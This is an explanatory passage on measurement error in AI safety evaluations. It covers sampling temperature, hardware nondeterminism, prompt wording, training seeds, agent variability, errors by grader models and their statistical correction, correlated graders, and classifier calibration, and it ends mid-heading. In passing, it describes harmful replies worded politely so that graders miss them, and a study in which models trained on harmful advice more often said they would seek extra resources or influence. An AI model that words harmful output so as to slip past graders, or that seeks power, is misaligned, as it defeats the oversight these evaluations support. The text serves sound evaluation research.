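The best number of answers per question depends on how random the answers are. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the variance within questions is twice the variance between them. Collecting two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third and collecting four cuts it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Repeated answers to a prompt, like paraphrases of one template, are not independent trials. A developer who collected five answers to each of 300 prompts and put all 1,500 into the simple formula would get a standard error of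 0.42 points instead of 0.71.

### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness doesn't necessarily make a score more precise. Miller advises against it unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, or 1/4 in total. At temperature 0 the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeats can no longer improve the precision.

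Changing the temperature can also change what the test measures. Suppose users at ordinary settings get harmful help in 30% of replies to a certain kind of request, but the model's most likely first word always begins a refusal. At temperature 0, the model would refuse every time and get a perfect score. The bias can also go the other way. Larsen found the fewest fully compliant replies at temperature 1, perhaps because the text had become less coherent. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy on their maths problems varied by up to 15 points with temperature, and that higher temperatures gave better peak scores.

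Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee the same answer twice either. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so rounding can make (*a* + *b*) + *c* differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, break long sums into pieces, and the order of addition depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests they handle together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the two answers differed from that word on.

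They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (how many requests are processed together). With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 6.3 points for the same model with random sampling, so temperature 0 made it no steadier. The two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, so there are many more points where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, and one changed token can change everything after it.

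The size of the test also matters. On 500 maths problems, the same reasoning model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, although over 90% of its answers differed at some point between set-ups. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, about 2% differed. This doubles memory use and running time, so few companies would use it for ordinary service. Yuan and colleagues did not test very large models, and their figures may not apply to current frontier systems.

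A tester who uses a company's online service can't control the batch in which a request is processed. According to Thinking Machines Lab, as summarised in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), answers vary mainly because servers group requests from different users into batches whose size changes with demand. Batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and rounding makes that order change the result. The lab rewrote the calculations to keep the same order for any batch, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but ran considerably slower. The public serving software SGLang now offers a similar option, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

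The evidence that hardware also affects scores when the temperature is above 0 is weak. Yuan and colleagues think it does, and report a standard deviation of 1.7 points between set-ups when they averaged 16 runs in each. But if single runs vary by 6.3 points, averages of 16 will vary by about 1.6 from chance alone, which leaves little variation to attribute to hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues found gaps of 6 and 8 points between the best and worst of five computer clusters, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between ten-run averages.

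A score can be imprecise even when it barely changes between runs. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, one model's scores had a standard deviation below 0.5 points over three runs at temperature 0. The paper warns against treating this spread as a confidence interval, because the choice of test items contributes far more uncertainty, which repeated runs on the same items don't measure.

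### Wording, format and answer order

A model's probabilities depend on every token in the prompt, including spaces and punctuation. A typo can split a common word into unusual tokens, and an unusual layout may have little resemblance to the training data. In multiple-choice tests, a model may choose a certain letter or position more often than others, so its score rises when more of the right answers have that letter or position.

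In the best-known result, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing only a prompt's format, such as its separators and capital letters, could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. That figure is an extreme case among many tasks and formats, and it came from LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, so it is no guide to the error in a test of a current model.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by altering the questions of several well-known tests without changing the right answers. A grading model and human experts checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of those checked kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many points of accuracy some of the models lost on average across six multiple-choice tests, using the most damaging change of each type.

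| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline drop of about 21% matches the worst entry, which belongs to an older, small model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better with padding but still lost 6 to 9 points with the worst word-level changes. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. Each figure reflects the most damaging change in its group, and each test ran only once, so chance probably accounts for part of the drop.

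Romanou and colleagues also report that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This result is weaker than it sounds because even a swap between two nearly equal models counts. They then split the variance much as Miller does, but use rewordings instead of repeated answers. Variation between versions of the same question made up about half of the total variance for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers had only one answer per version and could not separate the effect of wording from random sampling.

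Other studies find little effect on average. In *VarBench* (2024), paraphrasing a set of school maths problems moved most models' scores by less than 3 points, some up and others down. Shuffling the answer options on two other tests barely changed scores. On one test, most scores were identical to the decimal, which suggests the scoring method hardly depended on the order. This result is therefore poor evidence that order never matters.

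Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. If a rewording turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, the variance within questions is large while the average score barely changes. When each prompt has its own wording, the ordinary standard error already covers much of this variation, but it leaves out any systematic error that all the prompts share, such as a format that raises the failure rate by one percentage point. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, suggests treating the original wording of a question as one of many possible phrasings and checking whether the conclusions hold across a larger set. In practice, the developer could vary the format across the test.

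The studies also disagree about which prompts are equivalent. Typos and quotation marks harm performance far more than fluent paraphrases do. Other language models usually write these paraphrases, and may make a question easier by tidying it up. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) separates changes of tone, small surface errors and restructured sentences, because a model that handles one type may not handle another. *perturber* (2026), which proposes a standard set of changes, notes that research teams tend to write their own. A claim that a model is "robust to rewording" therefore means little without a list of the rewordings tested.

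A model's training also affects how much its scores vary. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) compared two models that write mathematical proofs. With a fixed prompt, the number of problems solved had a standard deviation of 1.5 for the first model and 6.7 for the second. With varied prompts, it was 5.6 for the first and 2.5 for the second. These numbers are rough because they come from only three seeds, but they show why researchers might attribute variation to the prompt or to random sampling depending on which model they study.

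Much less is known about how wording affects refusals. Benchmarks of wrongly refused requests mainly test each prompt separately, according to *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), so they can't show whether a small change of wording would reverse the decision. Scores also depend on the prompt given to the grader. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing this prompt moved one model's measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24 points.

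### Training seeds and the reasoning setting

Training also uses random numbers to set the starting values of new parameters and the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Scores varied more among these three versions than with any change to the data or method that the paper tested, although all three reasoned in Greek and at similar length.

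Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found much closer agreement between training seeds on a safety measure. He trained models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers, then asked them 180 questions about whether they would seek more resources or influence than a task needed. Two versions of one model, trained on entirely harmful advice with different seeds, gave the safe answer 12.1 and 12.4 points less often than a version trained on correct advice. Two seeds can't show the full spread, but some behaviours depend less on the seed than others. A claim that a training method makes models safer needs several training runs, but a claim about one released model does not, because users get that same model.

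Kaplan also checked his measurements by having each model answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, but the measured difference was typically about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the grader would. Few tests include a repeat check like this. Kaplan cites an estimate by Messing that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

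The reasoning setting had the largest effect. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points below the version trained on correct advice, well within the noise. The gap grew to 30.4 points with reasoning off. No number of repeats with reasoning on would have revealed this. Kaplan used two small open models and caused the change on purpose, so the gap may be a different size in other systems. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so evaluators should report the reasoning setting with any safety score. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

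### Agents, tools and computing limits

Scores for agents, which are models that take actions with tools such as a web browser, have more sources of variation. Each action affects the information the agent receives next, so a small early difference can lead to a different outcome. In a Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at 0 where the model allowed it, then tried paraphrased instructions and simulated tool failures. An early version of the study covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, and the conference version covers 15 models.

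The study scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent is good at the task. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which combines consistency with measures of robustness and of how well an agent predicts its own success. Most agents coped well with the simulated failures, but many still did worse when the instructions were paraphrased. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole industry.

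Consistency also affects what a developer can do about failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same accuracy may fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developer can fix those failures or keep the agent away from those tasks, but neither remedy works if it fails on different tasks each time.

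The computing environment can also change a score by more than any of the statistical errors described so far. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), a coding agent scored 0 when too many requests overloaded the service it relied on, and 0.347 when rerun without the overload. A developer's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that agent scores can vary drastically with the surrounding software, computing resources and sampling settings, which makes other companies' published results hard to reproduce. The developer averages four runs of each test and gives each task 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, except on one demanding test, where each task gets 32 processors and 48 GB.

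Testers also have to decide which interrupted runs count as failures. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, excludes runs interrupted by outside service failures but keeps runs in which the agent uses up the memory. That is reasonable for comparing agents under fixed limits. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, an agent that ran out of memory or time might have succeeded with more of either, so the score may understate what the model can do. Repeating the test under the same limits would only make the low score look more certain. Scores can also be too low when testers put too little effort into bringing out the model's full ability.

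## Errors made by the graders that score safety tests

The calculations so far assume that the developer's count of 8 harmful replies is correct. But the grader, which in large safety tests is usually a second language model, can make mistakes.

In the simplest set-up, the tester gives the grader the original request, the reply and a written rule for what counts as harmful, and the grader labels the reply "safe" or "unsafe". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate grader that combines several models. It first checks for a refusal and decodes any text in cipher or code. It then gives the reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help the reply gives. For most types of harm, a 2 on either score counts as a violation.

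### How often graders are wrong

A grader can miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. Its true positive rate is the share of harmful replies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless replies it flags. Testers estimate both rates by having people label a sample of the replies and treating those labels as correct.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on improving the safety of models that accept audio, compared its grader's verdicts with human judgments on 500 replies. People judged 186 replies unsafe, and the grader flagged 183 of those, a true positive rate of 98%. It also flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies, a false positive rate of 14%. The grader that Maple and colleagues used did worse, flagging 83.6% of violating replies and 37.9% of harmless ones, which was the best balance among the combinations they tried. They warn readers not to treat the benchmark's failure rates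 as precise estimates.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with more than 6,000 human labels on replies to harmful requests, most of which used jailbreaks. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, the graders were often right only about half the time, no better than guessing. But the researchers labelled only replies that another grader had flagged, which excluded nearly all the obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to hard cases, and the same graders would probably do much better on a test that included every reply.

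A grader's accuracy also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models recognise explicit harm such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A single error rate for a whole test can hide this difference.

The human marks are imperfect too. For the MLCommons benchmark, nine reviewers marked the same 40 replies. Their reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores behind it. A single reviewer then marked each of the remaining 819 replies, so nobody can tell how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

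### Correcting the failure rate

If a tester knows a grader's two error rates, it can work back from the share of flagged replies to the true failure rate. Call the true failure rate *θ*. Flags come from harmful replies that the grader catches and from harmless replies that it flags by mistake, so

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR} \times \theta + \text{FPR} \times (1-\theta)$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for *θ* gives

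$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

The developer observed a rate of 8/300, or 2.67%. The table shows what that rate implies for three possible graders, with the expected number of replies of each kind.

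| True positive rate | False positive rate | Harmful replies caught | False alarms | Harmful replies missed | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.1% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

Every grader in the table flagged 8 replies, but the highest corrected rate is seven times the lowest. Two of the three corrected rates lie outside the Wilson interval of 1.4% to 5.2%, which assumes that the grader marked every reply correctly.

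The grader with the highest true positive rate (TPR) produces the most misleading count here, because three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. When nearly all replies are harmless, even a small false positive rate (FPR) produces many false alarms. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. False alarms and missed failures cancel out when the true failure rate is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). For the first grader in the table, that rate is 4.8%, so the grader overstates the failure rate of any model that fails less often.

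Benchmark designers often accept false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. The MLCommons benchmark *AILuminate* (2025) used graders designed to miss as few as possible, since violations are rare and a missed one could be serious. Such graders are useful for finding dangerous replies that people will then check, but they give a poor estimate of how often a safe model fails unless the tester corrects for the false alarms.

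Grader errors also shrink the measured gap between two models. If the grader has the same error rates on both, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With the *SARSteer* rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 8.5 points.

### The cost of estimating the grader's error rates

The tester has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of human-marked replies, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in terms of failures is

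$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of test replies, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless replies in a separate set that people have marked. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend adds small adjustments for small samples.

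Suppose specialists mark 100 replies as harmful and 100 as harmless, and the grader flags 80 of the harmful replies and 1 of the harmless ones. The developer's corrected failure rate is 2.1%, but its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.93 for the uncorrected rate. A rough 95% interval runs from zero to about 5.5%. Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because the grader could easily have flagged none or three of the harmless replies instead of one. Marking more harmless replies would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the human marking, specialists would mark about eight harmless replies for each harmful one in this case.

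The developer could instead have people read all 300 test replies. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of human time, assuming that the grader can mark an unlimited number of further replies at almost no cost. A grader helps most when the true failure rate is near 50%, and it stops helping when failures are rare. If the true rate is 2.7%, a grader that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies has to be right about 98% of the time before the corrected estimate beats human marking alone. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, was good enough to beat human marking, though one of them was on an easier benchmark.

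The correction can work well when what is being measured is not rare. *SALUS* (2026) used it to estimate the share of tasks in a well-known set of database questions that contain mistakes. Its automated checker had a true positive rate of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 0.11 on 200 hand-checked tasks. The corrected estimate was 39%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 45%.

### When the correction fails

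The formula assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the test replies as on the human-marked ones. The MLCommons results show how badly this can fail. Across eight models, the grader flagged 11.08% of replies to plain harmful requests. Putting this figure into the formula with the measured error rates gives

$$\frac{0.1108-0.379}{0.836-0.379} = -0.59$$

A failure rate of −59% is impossible. The grader flagged only 11.08% of all replies, so it cannot have wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. That error rate was measured on a human-marked set of replies to jailbreaks, which Maple and colleagues say are much harder to judge, and the set came from a different mix of prompts and models. The correction gives a negative rate even for the benchmark's own jailbreaks, because the grader flagged only 18.65% of those replies.

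A grader's error rate can also change with the style of the replies. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style could raise a safety grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data. With a 24-point rise, the developer's grader would catch 56% of harmful replies instead of 80%, and the corrected failure rate would be 3.0% instead of 2.1%.

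Grader errors especially distort comparisons between models when the grader misses more failures from one model than from the other. Suppose a grader never raises a false alarm, but catches 80% of the harmful replies from a rival's model and only 30% of those from the developer's, perhaps because the developer's model words them more politely. If the rival's model gives 20 harmful replies and the developer's gives 27, the grader will flag 16 from the rival's and about 8 from the developer's, making the developer's model look twice as safe when it is actually less safe.

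*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers. One grader's TPR − FPR, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models put the wrong one ahead, and its interval excluded the true value. The error grows as TPR − FPR gets smaller, because the formula divides by it. Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model and reporting it with the results.

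A grader's true positive rate is hard to estimate for a safe model. A random sample of 100 replies from a model that fails 2% of the time would contain about two harmful ones, far too few for an estimate. The tester could collect harmful replies from less safe models, but the grader may have different error rates on those.

A different method, prediction-powered inference, takes the grader's average mark on the full test and adds the average difference between human and grader marks on a smaller sample. In Fiedler's simulations, where each model had its own human-marked sample, this method gave steadier results than the formula. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if failures are more common in the human-marked sample than in the test, whereas the formula stays unbiased as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. The best method therefore depends on whether the failure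 rate or the grader's accuracy is more likely to differ between the sample and the test.

### Variation between graders

A tester also has to choose a grader and write its instructions, and another reasonable choice might give a different score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes this variation in what he calls total evaluation error. He treats each test prompt and the model's reply as an item. With *N* items, *V* versions of the grader's instructions and *M* graders, the main parts of the variance are

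$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{grader}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{grader}}}{VM}$$

The first three terms cover differences between items, between wordings of the instructions, and between lenient and strict graders. The fourth covers graders that disagree about particular items, and the last covers instructions that affect some graders more than others. The full model also has terms for temperature, repeated runs and interactions between items and wordings.

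Adding prompts shrinks only the terms with *N* in the denominator. Suppose the failure rates from equally reasonable graders typically differ from their average by 1.5 percentage points. With one grader and 300 prompts, the total standard error is about 1.8 points. With 30,000 prompts, it falls only to about 1.5 points, but the ordinary formula gives 0.09.

Messing demonstrated this with data from Chatbot Arena. He treated the average verdict of three graders, each using five versions of the instructions, as the correct answer. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one grader using one version of the instructions did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the correct answer only 78% of the time.

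For safety, he used replies from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate. Dropping three refusals left 141 items. Three graders marked every item under several versions of the instructions, and 94% of the marks were "safe". The variance of the average score broke down as follows.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between graders | 43.8% |
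| Differences between items within a harm category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Instructions affecting graders differently | 12.4% |
| Each remaining source | under 5% |

The three sources that involve graders add up to 73%, and the figure stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one grader. In this study and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, a little worse than the 40% to 60% that Kaplan quotes. The true standard errors were therefore about two to three times the ordinary ones. If the same held for the developer's test, its standard error would be 2 to 3 points instead of 0.93.

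The problem is much smaller without a language-model grader. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Kaplan's grader also made little difference, but he compared models scored by the same grader, so much of its effect would cancel out.

Messing's method also predicts that using three graders and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost, compared with marking the 141 items once with one grader. Increasing this to five versions and eight repeats would cut the error by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Replacing some items with extra graders would cut the error by 9% without raising the original cost.

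These figures are a rough guide. Three graders are too few to show how much graders in general differ, and the 36 prompts cover only part of a much larger benchmark. The analysis also does not account for a grader being harsher on one tested model than another, which caused the reversal in Fiedler's study. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work. It has since replaced the original group of graders with one it trained itself, so the percentages do not describe AILuminate's current scores.

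The largest gap is that Messing's safety study measures only the graders' reliability, without checking whether they are right.

### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

A regulator may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this that accounts for the grader's mistakes. It starts by assuming the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if there are too few flags to fit that assumption.

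The first step is to translate the limit *α* into the share of replies that the grader would flag if the model were exactly at the limit:

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

For a limit of 5% and a grader with rates of 0.80 and 0.01, this is 4.95%. The second step subtracts a margin for uncertainty. To keep the chance of certifying a model at the limit to about 5%, the observed rate must be below

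$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}$$

If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the last two terms would disappear and the cut-off would be 2.9%. The model, with 2.67% of its replies flagged, would pass. If the developer estimates the error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, the cut-off falls to 2.3% and the model fails. Marking 1,000 harmless replies would raise the cut-off to 2.8%, and the model would pass.

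Feng and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing that the risk of a false certificate stays at the chosen level, but their theorem proves only that the risk is at most that level plus a remainder that shrinks as the test and the human-marked sets grow. The remainder falls with the square root of the sample size, and the theorem does not give its value, so with 100 marked replies it might not be small compared with 5%. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of model replies, the risk stayed close to 5%. They warn that the approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare, as they are in the running example.

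The main cost is statistical power, the chance that the test certifies a model that really is below the limit. Feng and colleagues prove that the power is always lower than it would be if the tester knew the error rates exactly, and they call the difference the "oracle gap". The test can even have less power than ignoring the grader and using the human marks alone. With large samples, using the grader is better only if

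$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{\theta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-\theta}\right]$$

If the true failure rate is 2.1%, the limit is 5%, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 1.37. The developer would then have a better chance of certifying the model from a random sample of human-marked replies, without the grader. A grader that caught 95% of failures and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies would reverse this result.

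Prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the new test in the experiments. Feng and colleagues defend their test because testers can use it to see how good the grader is and whether it is worth using. This is an advantage when choosing a grader, but they advise choosing on separate data, because picking the grader that looks best on the same human-marked replies makes false certificates more likely.

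### Why averaging several graders is not enough

Language models learn from similar data and often make the same mistakes, so using several as graders and taking a majority vote removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. If nine graders were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

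Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how similar the mistakes are. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

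$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

where *k* is the number of graders and *φ̄* is the average correlation. This is the same design effect that makes five paraphrases of one template worth fewer than five independent prompts. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs but were wrong on 9.1% of them. The best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two other sets of language questions and a test of choosing the better of two replies. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. The one exception was an unstable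 method that did better on one test but worse than a simple majority on another. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same developer.

None of these tasks was safety grading, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. When people split almost evenly, several models may reasonably choose the less popular answer, which Kohli counts as a shared error. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. A tester can't know which grader is best without human labels, so a panel may still be safer than a grader picked at random.

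*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same weakness in safety graders. For some requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three graders were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. The average of the graders' scores did not clearly match human ratings either.

Messing's advice to use several graders is still sound, because averaging reduces the effect of choosing an unusually lenient or strict one. On Chatbot Arena, averaging across three graders and five versions of the instructions raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when graders scored replies on a scale, but by only 1.3 points when they picked the better reply directly. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the graders share. Suppose three graders flag 7, 8 and 9 of the developer's 300 replies, and all of them miss the same 8 cleverly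 worded harmful ones. Their counts are close to each other, but the average of 8 is only about half the true number.

A developer can treat a panel of graders as a single grader and measure its true and false positive rates against human marks. This would catch errors that the graders share, as long as people also check a sample of the replies that the panel marked safe. The MLCommons grader was a combination of models, and only the comparison with human marks showed that it missed 16.4% of violations.

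## What the probabilities given by risk classifiers mean

A risk classifier usually scores live traffic for how likely it is to be harmful. If it gives a user's message a score of 0.973, the calculation doesn't guarantee that the message has a 97.3% chance of being harmful, though most people would read the score that way.

Many classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to label a text with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how the label becomes a score. The model calculates a raw number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software takes the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", *z*ᵤ and *z*ₛ, and rescales them into two numbers that add up to 1:

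$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of 3.58 gives 0.973. The formula turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimals as the computer stores. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free classifier, has an example in which a frame from a war film gets a violence score of 0.8599265510337075.

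*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives two reasons not to trust a classifier's scores as probabilities. Developers train classifiers mainly to give the right answer, so answers scored at 99.9% may not be right more often than answers scored at 95%. A classifier also has to divide 100% among the available answers, even when the input makes no sense. Liu and colleagues gave guard models a prompt containing only a single space. One model put the probability that the prompt was safe at 99.5%, and another put it at 29.4%.

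Providers have given similar warnings. OpenAI's older documentation, quoted in a forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, said that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide leaves out that sentence and calls the scores the model's "confidence". Google Cloud's *Moderating text* tells users not to depend on its scores for reliability or accuracy.

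### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the messages that it scores near 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the classifier's decisions into bins by confidence, which is the probability it gave to the answer it chose. A score of 0.027 therefore counts as 97.3% confidence in "safe". The tester then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

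$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where *B* with the subscript *m* is a bin and *N* is the number of decisions. Here is an invented example with 1,000 decisions.

| Confidence | Decisions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
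| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 85% | 12 | 8.4 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 10.9 |

The message with a score of 0.973 would fall in the 90–100% bin, where this classifier is right only 85% of the time. Even if the classifier were well calibrated, the last digit of that score would be as hard to justify as the one in "97.3% safe".

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If half the messages in a test are harmful, a classifier that scores every message 0.5 has an ECE of zero but does not separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

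### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

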